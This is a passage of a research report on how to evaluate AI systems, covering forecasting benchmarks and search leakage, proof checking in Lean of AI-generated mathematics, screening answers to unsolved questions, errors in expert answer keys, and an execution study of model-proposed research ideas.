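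In *ForecastGym* (November 2026), Tao, Li and Fan measured how much search leakage improves forecasts. Starting on 14 September 2026, they ran searches on four commercial search services every two days for 150 open prediction-market questions and saved the results. Because the questions were still open, the saved results could not contain information from after the event. For 60 of the questions, they repeated some of the searches after the outcomes were known, using each service's date filter where it had a suitable one. Gemini 3.8 Flash then made forecasts from each set of results.

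| Search results | Questions whose results all but stated the outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Saved while the questions were open (Tavily) | 10% | 0.224 |
| Searched later with a date filter (Serper) | 43% | 0.194 |
| Searched later with a date filter (Tavily) | 60% | 0.137 |
| Searched later with a date filter (Exa) | 92% | 0.080 |

The 10% in the first row consists mostly of false alarms and outcomes that were already clear at the time of the search. Exa's filter removed every result whose date was too recent, but passed the 61% of results that had no date. With leaked results from Exa or Tavily, Gemini seemed to forecast far better than the prediction markets, whose prices scored 0.176. The market score covers all 144 questions with a known outcome, so the comparison is rough, but the choice of questions is unlikely to explain a gap as large as Exa's.

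Using the saved search results, four models scored between 0.217 and 0.244 on the 144 questions, and all did worse than the market. Their average forecast was as well calibrated as the market's but had only about half the refinement. Tao and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to public information that was missing from the search results. Switching search services changed Gemini's score by up to 0.043, more than the gap between the best and worst of the four models. Researchers who publish a score therefore need to name the search service as well as the model.

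### Estimating how much a score owes to leakage

The usual check for leakage is to compare a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. If it does much better on the earlier events, the evaluator suspects that it remembers the outcomes. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (August 2026), Zhang and Stadie showed that this check can wrongly indicate leakage. They tested five leading models only on events that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none could have learned the outcomes in training. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier of these events. A model knows more about the world just after its cutoff than a year later, which produces the same pattern as leakage.

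An evaluator can't tell from a model's Brier score on old events how much of its accuracy comes from forecasting skill and how much from memory of the outcomes. A score of 0.12 might reflect skill alone, or the model might have scored a worse 0.20 without that memory. More scores of the same kind would fit both explanations equally well, so the evaluator needs some outside reference.

One possible reference is the cutoff itself. Honest knowledge should fade gradually, so a sudden jump in error for events just after the cutoff suggests leakage. Another is a *clean control*, a second model that cannot have seen the outcomes but whose knowledge fades in a similar way. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

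| Model | Brier score before the tested model's cutoff | Brier score after it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Clean control | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.03 |

The control's change of 0.03 is the effect of fading knowledge. The tested model's change is 0.03 larger, and this difference is the estimate of leakage. Adding it to the tested model's score on the old events gives an adjusted score of 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15. The two models need to lose knowledge at a similar rate, but they don't need to be equally good. When Zhang and Stadie used the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo as a deliberately bad control, the estimated leakage rose.

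Even a faint memory of the outcome can distort a model's score. Suppose a model with no memory of an event would give it a probability of 0.4, and the event happened. Its Brier score would be 0.36. If a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.7, the score falls to 0.09. The Brier score squares the error, so halving the error removes three-quarters of the penalty.

Zhang and Stadie tested their method by training two copies of a model on the same documents, except that only one copy's documents stated the outcomes of forecasting questions. Training on one such document improved the score by about 0.01, and training on 64 improved it by 0.063. On questions with no added documents, the two copies scored about the same. The method detected this planted leakage, but its estimate at the cutoff was about twice the true average, partly because the extra training had made the model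 worse on later events.

Among current models, there was one clear sign of leakage, a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). Tests of five other models against a matched control found no significant leakage, but could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.10. Many of the differences people want to measure between models are no larger than that, so the adjustment can correct a badly inflated backtest but can't yet show that a small lead is real.

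### Live tests and the comparison with people

The nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which avoids leaked outcomes by asking only about events that haven't happened yet. According to Epoch AI, the system collects new questions and outcomes every night. *Market questions* come from forecasting websites and often concern one-off events. *Dataset questions* come from templates filled with regularly updated figures, such as economic statistics and share prices.

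In October 2025, the best model's Brier score was 0.101 and the superforecasters' was 0.081, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. A straight-line projection put the two level in late 2026, but several systems had already caught up in the latest published standings, from July 2026. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranks a system from Cassi AI first and reports no significant difference between superforecasters and the best entries from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. It breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines forecasts from several models.

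The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so comparing them with newer systems depends on a statistical extrapolation that the Forecasting Research Institute says becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes this its main objection. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

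A comparison with people forecasting at the same time gives a similar result. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question on Metaculus's own scale (not the Brier scale). This difference was far too small to be statistically significant, though people still took the top four places among individual forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

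Market questions have another weakness. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, so a program that copied the price would be hard to beat. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous blogger Dominus (2026) counted 442 entries that had scored worse than the price by 11 August 2026. After a correction for testing 527 forecasters, none had beaten it significantly, including the superforecasters and Cassi's system. High scores on these questions therefore show that a forecaster uses available information well, but not necessarily that it adds new information.

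The best AI systems now forecast ordinary news and economic questions about as well as the best people, but it is less clear that they can forecast a research field. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a list of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one within months. Events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, so this one proves little, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest a bias.

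Alexander also discusses *conditional forecasts*, such as how likely a result is if a funder doubles its spending. About a year earlier, models had done significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, and newer results weren't available. Conditional forecasts matter for anyone choosing what to fund, but they are harder to score because nobody learns what would have happened if the condition had not been met.

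### Forecasting scientific results

CUSP, the benchmark of Wu and colleagues, covers 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026, in eight disciplines. For each advance, six models faced up to four tasks: judging whether it would happen, choosing the method that would achieve it from a list, describing such a method themselves, and predicting the date. This is how they did on advances from after their training cutoffs:

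| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Will it happen? | No model above 53% correct (guessing gives 50%) |
| Which method will work? | 43% to 79% correct (guessing gives 25%) |
| Describe a method | 3.3 to 5.0 out of 10 |
| When will it happen? | Typical forecast 4 to 26 months too late |

Wu and colleagues conclude that models can recognise plausible mechanisms but can't reliably tell which advances will happen. Their results on mechanisms support the first claim, but the evidence for the second is weaker because they wrote the questions from advances that had already happened, plus altered versions that had not. In the opioid example from the beginning of this report, GPT-5.4 reasonably answered "no" because such a narrow finding was unlikely to appear by a given date. If a thousand findings that specific each have a 5% chance, a good forecaster will give each one 5%. But if an evaluator keeps the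 50 that happened and adds 50 that didn't, that forecaster will get a Brier score of about 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would get by always answering 50%.

The models were also no better at judging whether an advance would happen when the advance came before their training cutoff. GPT-5.4 was right about half the time both before and after the cutoff. The task therefore seems hard for reasons other than having to predict the future, such as having to tell a real finding from a slightly altered one.

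When people and GPT-4o had the same background material on 100 advances in AI, people were right about whether something would happen 73% of the time, against 52.5% for GPT-4o. However, GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and many of the events had already happened when people answered. The researchers told them to skip any they recognised, but some may have remembered more than they realised.

CUSP also includes questions about events that had not yet happened, which avoids the selection problem. One concerned OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI systems operate a computer. In April 2026 the record was 79.6%, and the models had to forecast when it would reach 83%. It did so in May, earlier than any model had predicted.

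*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested a narrower skill, predicting what researchers will find if they run a given experiment. Experts took 405 experiments in physics, chemistry and biology from papers published after March 2025 and described each set-up without the results. Fifteen models without web search were right 14% to 26% of the time, and human specialists were right about 20% of the time. Many questions required a number within a set range or a written explanation, so these scores are not comparable with scores from guessing on a multiple-choice test.

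The larger difference between the models and the specialists was in judging which of their predictions to trust. Both rated from 1 to 5 how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. The specialists were right about 5% of the time on experiments they rated least predictable and about 80% of the time on those they rated most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave, and their stated confidence was no better a guide to their accuracy.

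A laboratory could use the specialists' ratings to skip experiments with predictable results, but there would not be many. If accuracy was at least 5% in every group and 20% overall, the group with 80% accuracy can contain at most a fifth of the experiments. The models also did better on experiments that the specialists considered predictable, which suggests that people could choose the questions and models could help answer them. But the newest models in the study date from late 2025, and current models' ratings may be more informative.

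### Checking forecasts before the events

An evaluator who can't wait for the outcomes can still check whether a set of forecasts makes sense together. Tao and colleagues mention work that scores forecasters in this way. Suppose a model answers two questions about a benchmark:

- Will any AI system score at least 90% by 30 June 2027? Probability: 0.5.
- Will any AI system score at least 90% by 31 December 2027? Probability: 0.4.

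Any system that reaches 90% by June has also done so by December, so the second probability cannot be lower than the first. This *consistency check* shows that at least one forecast is wrong, though not which one. It also shows how to improve them, because replacing both with 0.45 gives a better total Brier score whatever happens:

| When a system first reaches 90% | Total for 0.5 and 0.4 | Total for 0.45 and 0.45 |
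|---|---|---|
| By June | 0.610 | 0.605 |
| Between July and December | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| Not in 2027 | 0.410 | 0.405 |

Other checks work the same way. The probabilities that something will and won't happen must add up to 1. The chance that two things both happen must equal the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given that the first happens. Evaluators can use this second rule to test conditional forecasts even if the condition never comes true.

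Passing these checks does not make a forecast accurate. If the model had given probabilities of 0.05 and 0.10, its answers would have been consistent, but they would have scored very badly if a system had reached 90% in March. A model that gives 0.5 for both questions also passes, but its answers give the reader no information. Consistency checks can reveal faulty reasoning about developments in a field whose outcomes won't be known for years, but they can't detect a mistaken assumption that affects every answer in the same way.

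### Long-form forecasts

Research on forecasting models mostly leaves out essays about where a field is going. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, for example, does not cover them. Training a model to forecast requires a score for each answer, and it is unclear how to grade an essay about the future.

The written answers in CUSP are a step in this direction, although each deals with one problem instead of a whole field. A model judge scored them on several qualities, including how closely the proposed method matched the one that succeeded. The overall score rose from 3.3 out of 10 for GPT-4o to 5.0 for GPT-5.4. The score for specific detail rose from 2.9 to 6.2, but the score for matching the successful method rose only from 2.2 to 3.3. Most of the improvement was therefore in detail and originality, and a reader who saw only the overall score would overestimate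 the gain in foresight.

An evaluator could instead split an essay into separate claims and turn each one into a question with a resolution date and a resolution source. This makes the claims checkable, but the score then depends on which claims the evaluator picks and how precisely the essay states them. An essay would also lose no points for omissions, even if it never mentioned the development that transformed the field.

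One possible solution is to test whether the essay helps its readers make better forecasts. Someone who has not seen the essay would write 50 forecasting questions about the field. One group of specialists would answer them after reading the essay, and a similar group would answer without it. If the readers' average Brier score was 0.19 and the other group's was 0.22, the essay would seem to have helped, although 50 questions would be too few to confirm a difference that small. A persuasive but mistaken essay would make its readers' scores worse, and one that missed the main development would not help them with questions about it. The test would still not show whether the essay's explanations were right, since readers can arrive at accurate probabilities through faulty reasoning.

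## Checking answers to questions nobody has answered

Unlike forecasts, hard questions have no date on which events will settle them, so a grader needs some way of checking the answer itself. A computer may be able to check every step of a mathematical proof. If someone asks which science-fiction novel they half remember, a person can read the suggested book and see whether the plot fits. Philosophers can check the arithmetic in an answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, but they have no agreed way of deciding whether the conclusion is right.

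### What a proof checker settles

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts on 372 open problems, all produced by an unreleased model. About 45% came with some code in Lean, a proof-checking language, according to the Xena blog's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used.

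Lean accepts a step only if it follows, by fixed rules, from definitions, stated assumptions and earlier results. Anyone who had tried to write the faulty argument in Lean would have got stuck where the sign was wrong. Lean can have bugs, and has had one that could let a false proof through. But a complete Lean proof is still much stronger evidence than a specialist's opinion that an argument looks right.

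The check applies only to the formal statement, which may not be the one people care about. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone wrote it in Lean with a faulty definition that counts every positive whole number as prime, Lean would accept a trivial proof based on 10 = 1 + 9, 12 = 1 + 11 and so on.

Some mistakes in a formal statement get noticed because they make it false, and so impossible to prove. Xena gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The Lean version doesn't exclude zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample, but Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement. Mistakes that leave a statement true but make it easier to prove are more dangerous.

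Such a mistake is harder to spot when the statement needs more definitions. One of OpenAI's papers proves that the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition, so Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, see little room for rigging. The company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra, in Lean, but the meaning of the formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. That is reasonable here, because a wrong definition of one of the groups would probably have made the list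 false and the proof impossible.

A manuscript can also come with Lean code that doesn't prove its main result. Of the 290 theorems with code, Xena counts around 38 where the code doesn't state that result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the full conjecture. A formal proof may also assume earlier results that nobody has formalised, or contain gaps marked with a placeholder. The proofs in Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research mathematics translated into Lean by AI, have no placeholders, but according to the site, people still need to check whether the formal statements match the original papers.

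Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues reported that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena said that nobody had tested this systematically, but that there was no reason to expect failures. Even running the code can be difficult. Xena describes running out of memory on Anthropic's 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and having to borrow a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory.

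Proof checkers can't measure a theorem's importance. Leech and colleagues mention that the release includes proofs for 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but AI systems drew up that list. A proof can also pass the checker without anyone understanding the result. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations from an advisory group of mathematicians, asks AI companies to pay for work that helps people understand such proofs. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from a summit of 32 mathematicians, similarly recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice, with subject experts guiding it.

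The advisory group also asks companies to state how many problems of similar difficulty their models failed to solve. OpenAI reported that its model tried about 4,000 problems, so the 372 with results are about 9% of the total. By OpenAI's count, 63% of the 372 are full solutions, or about 6% of all the problems tried. Both rates are impressive, but readers could not have calculated them from the manuscripts alone.

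### Screening answers to unsolved questions

Most hard questions have no formal version, so people have to check the answers. In UQ, Nie and colleagues use language models to reduce the number of answers people must read. They began with every unanswered question on 80 Stack Exchange sites.

| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Unanswered questions | about 3 million |
| After rules on age, views and votes | 33,916 |
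| After filtering by language models | 7,685 |
| After human review | 500 |

In the third stage, one model tried to answer each question. A second model then estimated how likely that answer was to be correct and how likely experts were to solve the question. It also judged whether the question was clear, solvable in principle and objective. The objectivity requirement should exclude most philosophical disputes. The procedure can't guarantee that a question is hard, since some go unanswered only because nobody qualified has tried to answer them.

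Nie and colleagues call their screening programs *validators*. The main one has three stages:

1. A model reads only the answer and infers what question it responds to. If the inferred question differs from the real one, the answer fails.
2. The model looks for factual, arithmetical and logical errors.
3. The model judges whether the answer is correct and complete.

Each stage runs three times, and a single rejection is enough to fail the answer. An answer therefore needs nine approvals.

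To test the validators, Nie and colleagues needed questions with known answers. They took 500 from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions written by experts, and had five models answer 100 each. Only 65 of the 500 answers were correct. The table shows how several validators judged the answers. *Precision* is the share of passed answers that are correct, and *recall* is the share of correct answers that pass. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

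| Validator | Answers passed | Correct among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pass everything) | 500 | 65 | 13% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asked once | 445 | 59 | 13% | 91% |
| o3, asked once | 246 | 51 | 21% | 78% |
| o3, nine approvals | 71 | 22 | 31% | 34% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, nine approvals each | 40 | 16 | 40% | 25% |

Asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet once was almost useless because it approved nearly everything. The strictest validator tripled the share of correct answers among those it approved, so an expert would have to read two or three answers to find a correct one instead of seven or eight. However, it also discarded three-quarters of the correct answers. Accuracy is a misleading measure when nearly all the answers are wrong. This validator was 85.4% accurate, but rejecting all 500 answers would have been right 87% of the time.

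Precision, the share of passed answers that are correct, also falls as the questions get harder and fewer answers are correct. The o3 validator passed about 34% of correct answers and 11% of wrong ones. When 13% of all answers are correct, its precision is 31%. If only 4% were correct, its precision would be about 11%.

The o3 validator passed at least one answer to 144 of the 500 unsolved questions. People were able to check answers to 91 of these and confirmed correct ones for 10, or 11%. Six of the 10 questions were in mathematics. Many of the rejected answers cited references that do not exist, which the validator could not detect because it had no web access. The true share may be somewhat higher, because showing that an answer is wrong is usually easier than showing that it is right, so wrong answers are overrepresented among those checked.

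In a smaller test, reviewers and the validator both judged four models' answers to 25 of the questions. They agreed on every answer from three of the models and on 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. But the reviewers accepted only one of the 100 answers, so a validator that rejected everything would have agreed with them 99% of the time.

The validators can't rank models either. When Nie and colleagues ranked five models with six validators, the order changed unpredictably from one validator to the next. The project's website therefore ranks models by the number of answers that people have confirmed, and that number has stopped growing. In mid-2026, UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* still listed 10 solved questions and only nine systems, none of them released in 2026. GPT-5 had passed the validator on 88 questions, more than any other system, but had no confirmed answers. That may only be because nobody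 has checked those 88 answers. A benchmark that depends on volunteer experts can fall behind the models even if its questions are still good.

### When judging is easier than answering

UQ relies on the idea that checking an answer can take less skill than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 is correct. The answer contains what the checker needs, as does a program that someone can run or a quotation with a page number. Counterexamples are often easier to check than general proofs, because a reader only has to confirm that one object has the stated properties. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results.

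Rejecting an answer can be easier still, because one fatal error is enough. A reader who finds that a historical answer depends on an invented letter can reject it without knowing what happened.

As evidence for this gap between answering and judging, Nie and colleagues report that o3 answered about 20% of the exam questions correctly but was right about 65% of the time when judging other models' answers. These numbers are hard to compare because a judge chooses between only two options and would be right half the time by guessing, while an exam question has many possible answers. The rise in precision from 13% to 40% is better evidence that judging adds information.

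Judging an answer is no easier than producing one when the answer contains little that a reader can check. For example, someone who asks a model to identify a novel can look up a title it gives, but has to repeat the search to check a claim that no such novel exists. Judging is also hard when the decisive error is one wrong sign in a long proof, or when the checker lacks the necessary sources, as the validator did with invented references.

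A more serious problem is that a judge may share the misconceptions of the answer's author. Every model that Nie and colleagues tested as a simple judge overrated its own answers and those of other models from the same company. The nine-approval procedure removed most of this bias on the exam questions, where the researchers could compare its verdicts with the answer key, but nobody can make that comparison on unsolved questions.

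### Errors in expert answer keys

Even answer keys written by experts contain mistakes. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse compared the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam with the scientific literature and reported that about 29% of the official answers conflicted with published evidence. For example, the official answer to a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 was oganesson, an artificial element. Only a few atoms of oganesson have ever existed, each for about a millisecond, and it may not be a gas. In a later review organised by the exam's makers, experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health.

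The gap between 29% and 18% shows that people can disagree even about how many answers are wrong. Both figures are large enough to affect comparisons. If 18% of a key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 82%. A model that scores much higher has probably seen the key or makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote it.

Errors in the key also distort tests of validators. The strictest UQ validator passed 40 answers, 16 correct and 24 wrong according to the key, which gives a precision of 40%. If six of the 24 were actually correct, the true precision was 55%. Any wrong answers among the 16 would lower it. The exam questions that Nie and colleagues used cover many subjects, so the error rates for chemistry and biology may not apply to all of them.

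For tasks with many possible solutions, experts can write a detailed rubric instead of a single answer, but a rubric can also be wrong. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes how the UK's AI Security Institute graded laboratory plans written by models from 2024. One task was to make a petunia resistant to a pesticide without letting the new gene spread to other plants. A model judge went through the rubric level by level, from 0 to 10, and stopped at the first requirement the plan did not meet. It scored each plan ten times, and the final score was the median. A score of 5 or more meant the plan could work.

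Experts then marked a small sample of plans that had scored at least 5, and lowered the scores of more than 70%, usually because the plan described a generic *vector* (the DNA that carries a new gene into a cell) when the rubric required a named one. The model judge had been lenient, and the experts followed the rubric closely instead of using their own judgement.

This disagreement does not show whether those plans would have failed in a laboratory. Pencharz and colleagues ask whether naming the vector makes success more likely. If it doesn't, the rubric should drop the requirement, and the lenient scores would have been more accurate. They also warn that a plan will score low if it uses a valid method that the rubric's writers did not think of. This is a particular problem for hard questions, where the most valuable answer may be one no expert expected.

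### Questions with no agreed check

When experts disagree about the answer to a question, an answer key would only reflect the view of the side that wrote it, but evaluators can still test the reasoning that leads to an answer. *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) does this. In Newcomb's problem, you may take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. *Evidential decision theory* recommends taking only the closed box, because people who do so usually find the million. *Causal decision theory* recommends taking both, because your choice can't change what is already inside.

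Some questions in the dataset have answers that both sides accept, such as what causal decision theory recommends in a given case. Others ask what someone should do, and the researchers record the replies as the model's attitude rather than marking them right or wrong. Models that did better on the questions with accepted answers also tended to favour evidential decision theory. This does not show that the theory is correct, since models could have learned both the skill and the preference from the same training texts. But the design lets researchers measure one necessary ability, understanding what each theory implies, without having to take sides.

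Evaluators can also have two models argue for different answers and let a judge choose. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this with questions about short stories. The debaters could read and quote the story, but the judge could not read it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. For model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

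These results show that arguments can help a judge find the truth when the text supports one side. It is unclear how far they apply to the Sleeping Beauty problem, where everyone has the same information and no quotation can settle the question. A debate could still expose a miscalculation or an unstated assumption. But if one side wins most of the debates, that could be because its position is right or because its position is easier to defend in a few paragraphs, and there is no known answer to check against.

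Discussion among experts, as in TASTE, can clear up misreadings but has the same limitation.

Evaluators can rely less on judgement by grading an answer in parts. Suppose a model's answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem is one third, supported by the following argument. In 1,000 runs of the experiment, the coin will land heads about 500 times, producing about 500 awakenings, and tails about 500 times, producing about 1,000. About one third of all awakenings therefore follow heads.

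| Part of the answer | How to check it |
|---|---|
| One third of awakenings follow heads | Do the arithmetic |
| Defenders of one half argue that she learns nothing new on waking | Compare with what they have written |
| If each awakening counts equally, her probability should be one third | Check the logic, in Lean if necessary |
| Each awakening should count equally | No agreed method |

Half of all *runs* also involve heads, and defenders of one half can accept every number in the example. The two sides disagree about which proportion should guide her belief. A good answer should make this choice explicit and give reasons for it. Two graders who disagree about the conclusion could still agree that an answer leaves this choice unstated or misrepresents the other side.

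They may not agree on how convincing the reasons are. An evaluator can measure how much this depends on the graders' own views by recruiting people from both camps and giving them equally careful answers for each conclusion. With invented scores out of 10, the result might look like this:

| Graders | Answer defending one half | Answer defending one third |
|---|---|---|
| Believe one half | 7.5 | 6.0 |
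| Believe one third | 6.2 | 7.3 |

On average, each camp rates the answer it agrees with 1.3 points higher than the other, but the two answers' average ratings across both camps differ by only 0.2 points. A balanced panel avoids favouring either side, but its average is not evidence that the truth lies in the middle.

Strategic questions add disagreements about facts and values. One example is whether a small country should train its own language model or pay for access to a foreign one. The answer depends partly on forecasts of prices and of whether a supplier will cut off access, which evaluators can eventually score. It also depends on how much the country should pay for independence, a value judgment that no event can settle. Even the outcome is weak evidence of whether the country chose well. If it trains its own model and never loses foreign access, it may have wasted its money, or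 it may have bought sensible insurance against something that did not happen.

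## Carrying the ideas out

In an *execution study*, people with enough time carry out a set of research ideas and then judge the results. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had researchers carry out 43 of the proposals on prompting from the 2024 ideation study. Reviewers in that earlier study had judged the model's ideas more novel than human ones.

### Forty-three projects

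Sixty-six researchers signed up and 43 finished. Each named the topics they could work on, such as factuality or coding, and received a randomly chosen proposal on one of them, without learning whether a person or the model had written it. If the researchers had picked their own proposals, the most experienced might have taken the most promising ones. The finished projects covered 19 ideas from people and 24 from the model. Researchers had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and they spent 103 hours on average. Then 58 reviewers, who also did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the papers, about four per project. Pay alone came to roughly $120,000, which helps to explain why few people evaluate ideas this way.

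The researchers could change experimental details, such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. They had to list every change, and Si and colleagues checked the lists. Human ideas averaged 2.9 changes and the model's ideas averaged 3.1. One researcher found a proposal so vague that carrying it out meant inventing part of the method, so Si and colleagues ended that project.

Reviewers also scored how faithfully each finished paper followed the original plan. Human ideas scored 6.5 out of 10 and the model's scored 6.4, where 6 means that the core idea is intact despite some notable changes. Code quality was the same for both groups, but researchers spent longer on human ideas, 113 hours compared with 94 for the model's. With so few projects, this difference could be chance, but people may also stop sooner when a method isn't working.

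### Scores before and after

The reviewers of the finished projects used nearly the same form as the reviewers of the proposals, so four scores are available for both stages. The table gives averages over ideas, on scales from 1 to 10.

| Score | Human, proposal | Human, project | Change | Model, proposal | Model, project | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
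| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

The model's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures as proposals, but lower on all four as finished projects. The human ideas' scores barely changed, except for the overall score. Neither group did well on the overall scale, where 3 means a clear rejection from a major AI conference, 4 means "ok but not good enough", and 6 is just above the threshold for acceptance.

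### What the statistics support

Whether the human ideas scored significantly higher once carried out depends on the unit of analysis. When each of the 181 reviews counts as one observation, human ideas scored significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness, overall quality and soundness, which was scored only for finished projects. Novelty did not differ significantly. When each of the 43 ideas counts as one observation, no difference is significant.

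The analysis by idea is safer because reviews of the same paper are not independent. The two analyses also used different tests. The tests on reviews were one-sided, meaning they could detect only lower scores for the model's ideas, which halves the p-value when the difference goes in the expected direction. Calculating back from the published p-values gives a plausible range of about zero to 1.2 points for the human lead of 0.56 on the overall score.

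The clearest result is that the model's ideas fell significantly further than human ideas on all four scores when they were carried out. Si and colleagues subtracted each idea's score as a proposal from its score as a project, then compared the 24 changes for the model's ideas with the 19 for human ideas. The p-values were between 0.001 and 0.025 after a correction for multiple tests. Si and colleagues explain that 43 projects are enough because comparing each idea with itself removes the large variation in quality between ideas.

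That explanation is only partly right. Subtracting an earlier score removes variation only if ideas that scored well the first time also tend to score well the second time. If both sets of scores have standard deviation s and their correlation is r, the variance of the change is

2s²(1 − r)

which is smaller than s² only when r is above 0.5. In this study the correlations between the two stages ranged from −0.32 to 0.21, so the subtraction probably added noise.

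The comparison of declines still gave a clear result because it measured a much larger difference. On excitement, the model's ideas scored 1.25 points higher than the human ideas as proposals and 0.59 points lower once carried out, so they fell 1.84 points further. They would still have fallen 1.25 points further if the two groups had ended up equal. A significant difference in declines therefore shows that the model's lead on paper did not last, but not that the human ideas turned out better.

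Some of the fall might have happened without any experiments. The 24 model ideas in this study had scored 5.38 overall as proposals, while the system's own choices in the 2024 study averaged 4.85. A high average from two or three reviewers is partly luck, and new reviewers would probably have given those proposals lower scores. The drop in novelty scores also suggests this, since running an experiment doesn't make a method less new. But reviewers may have noticed more similarities to earlier work once they saw the details, or poor results may have lowered their opinion of everything else. Having a second panel rate the original proposals would show how much of the fall came from carrying them out.

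Within each group, proposal scores correlated only weakly with project outcomes and gave almost no indication of which projects would turn out well. The samples are small, and with 24 ideas a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be significant, so the ratings could still have modest predictive value. But a research group could not rely on them to choose its next project.

### Why the model's ideas lost ground

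Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work. One wrote of a model's idea for reducing bias, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper", and added that the outcome was hard to predict. Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, and they also paid more attention to missing baselines, unusual metrics and the cost of running the method, which the proposal reviewers had mostly ignored.

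This explains why scores might fall in general, but not why scores for the model's ideas fell further. Reviewers also had to guess whether the human ideas would work, and on average they guessed about right. They must have been readier to assume that the model's proposals would work. Those proposals were longer and more detailed, which may have made them more convincing, but the study did not test this.

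Another possible explanation is that the researchers weakened the model's ideas by changing them. The model often proposed large human evaluations that were too expensive to run. One of its ideas, about prompting a model to play people from different cultures, included having native speakers rate the replies. A reviewer of the proposal singled out this plan as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea used a model judge instead, and a reviewer of the finished paper complained about the lack of manual evaluation. Six of the model's ideas lost a human evaluation in this way, and none of the human ideas did. When Si and colleagues excluded these six, the average fall in the overall score was 2.01 points instead of 1.98, and the differences from the human ideas remained significant. The changes therefore explain little of the result.

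The study is strong evidence that attractive proposals can disappoint, but its ideas all concerned prompting, so the result may not hold for research that requires training large models or working in a laboratory. The study also used a model from 2024, so it is weak evidence about the ideas of current models.

### Choosing experiments for a given problem

TasteVal (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) judges ideas by a measured result instead of by reviewers. It compares models with 24 human experts on eight AI research tasks. One published example, not used in the benchmark, is to select training text in nine languages from a pool ten times too large, so that a small language model trained on it predicts new text as well as possible. A coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, ran everyone's experiments and was not told whether it was working for a person or a model. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours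 on a single processor.

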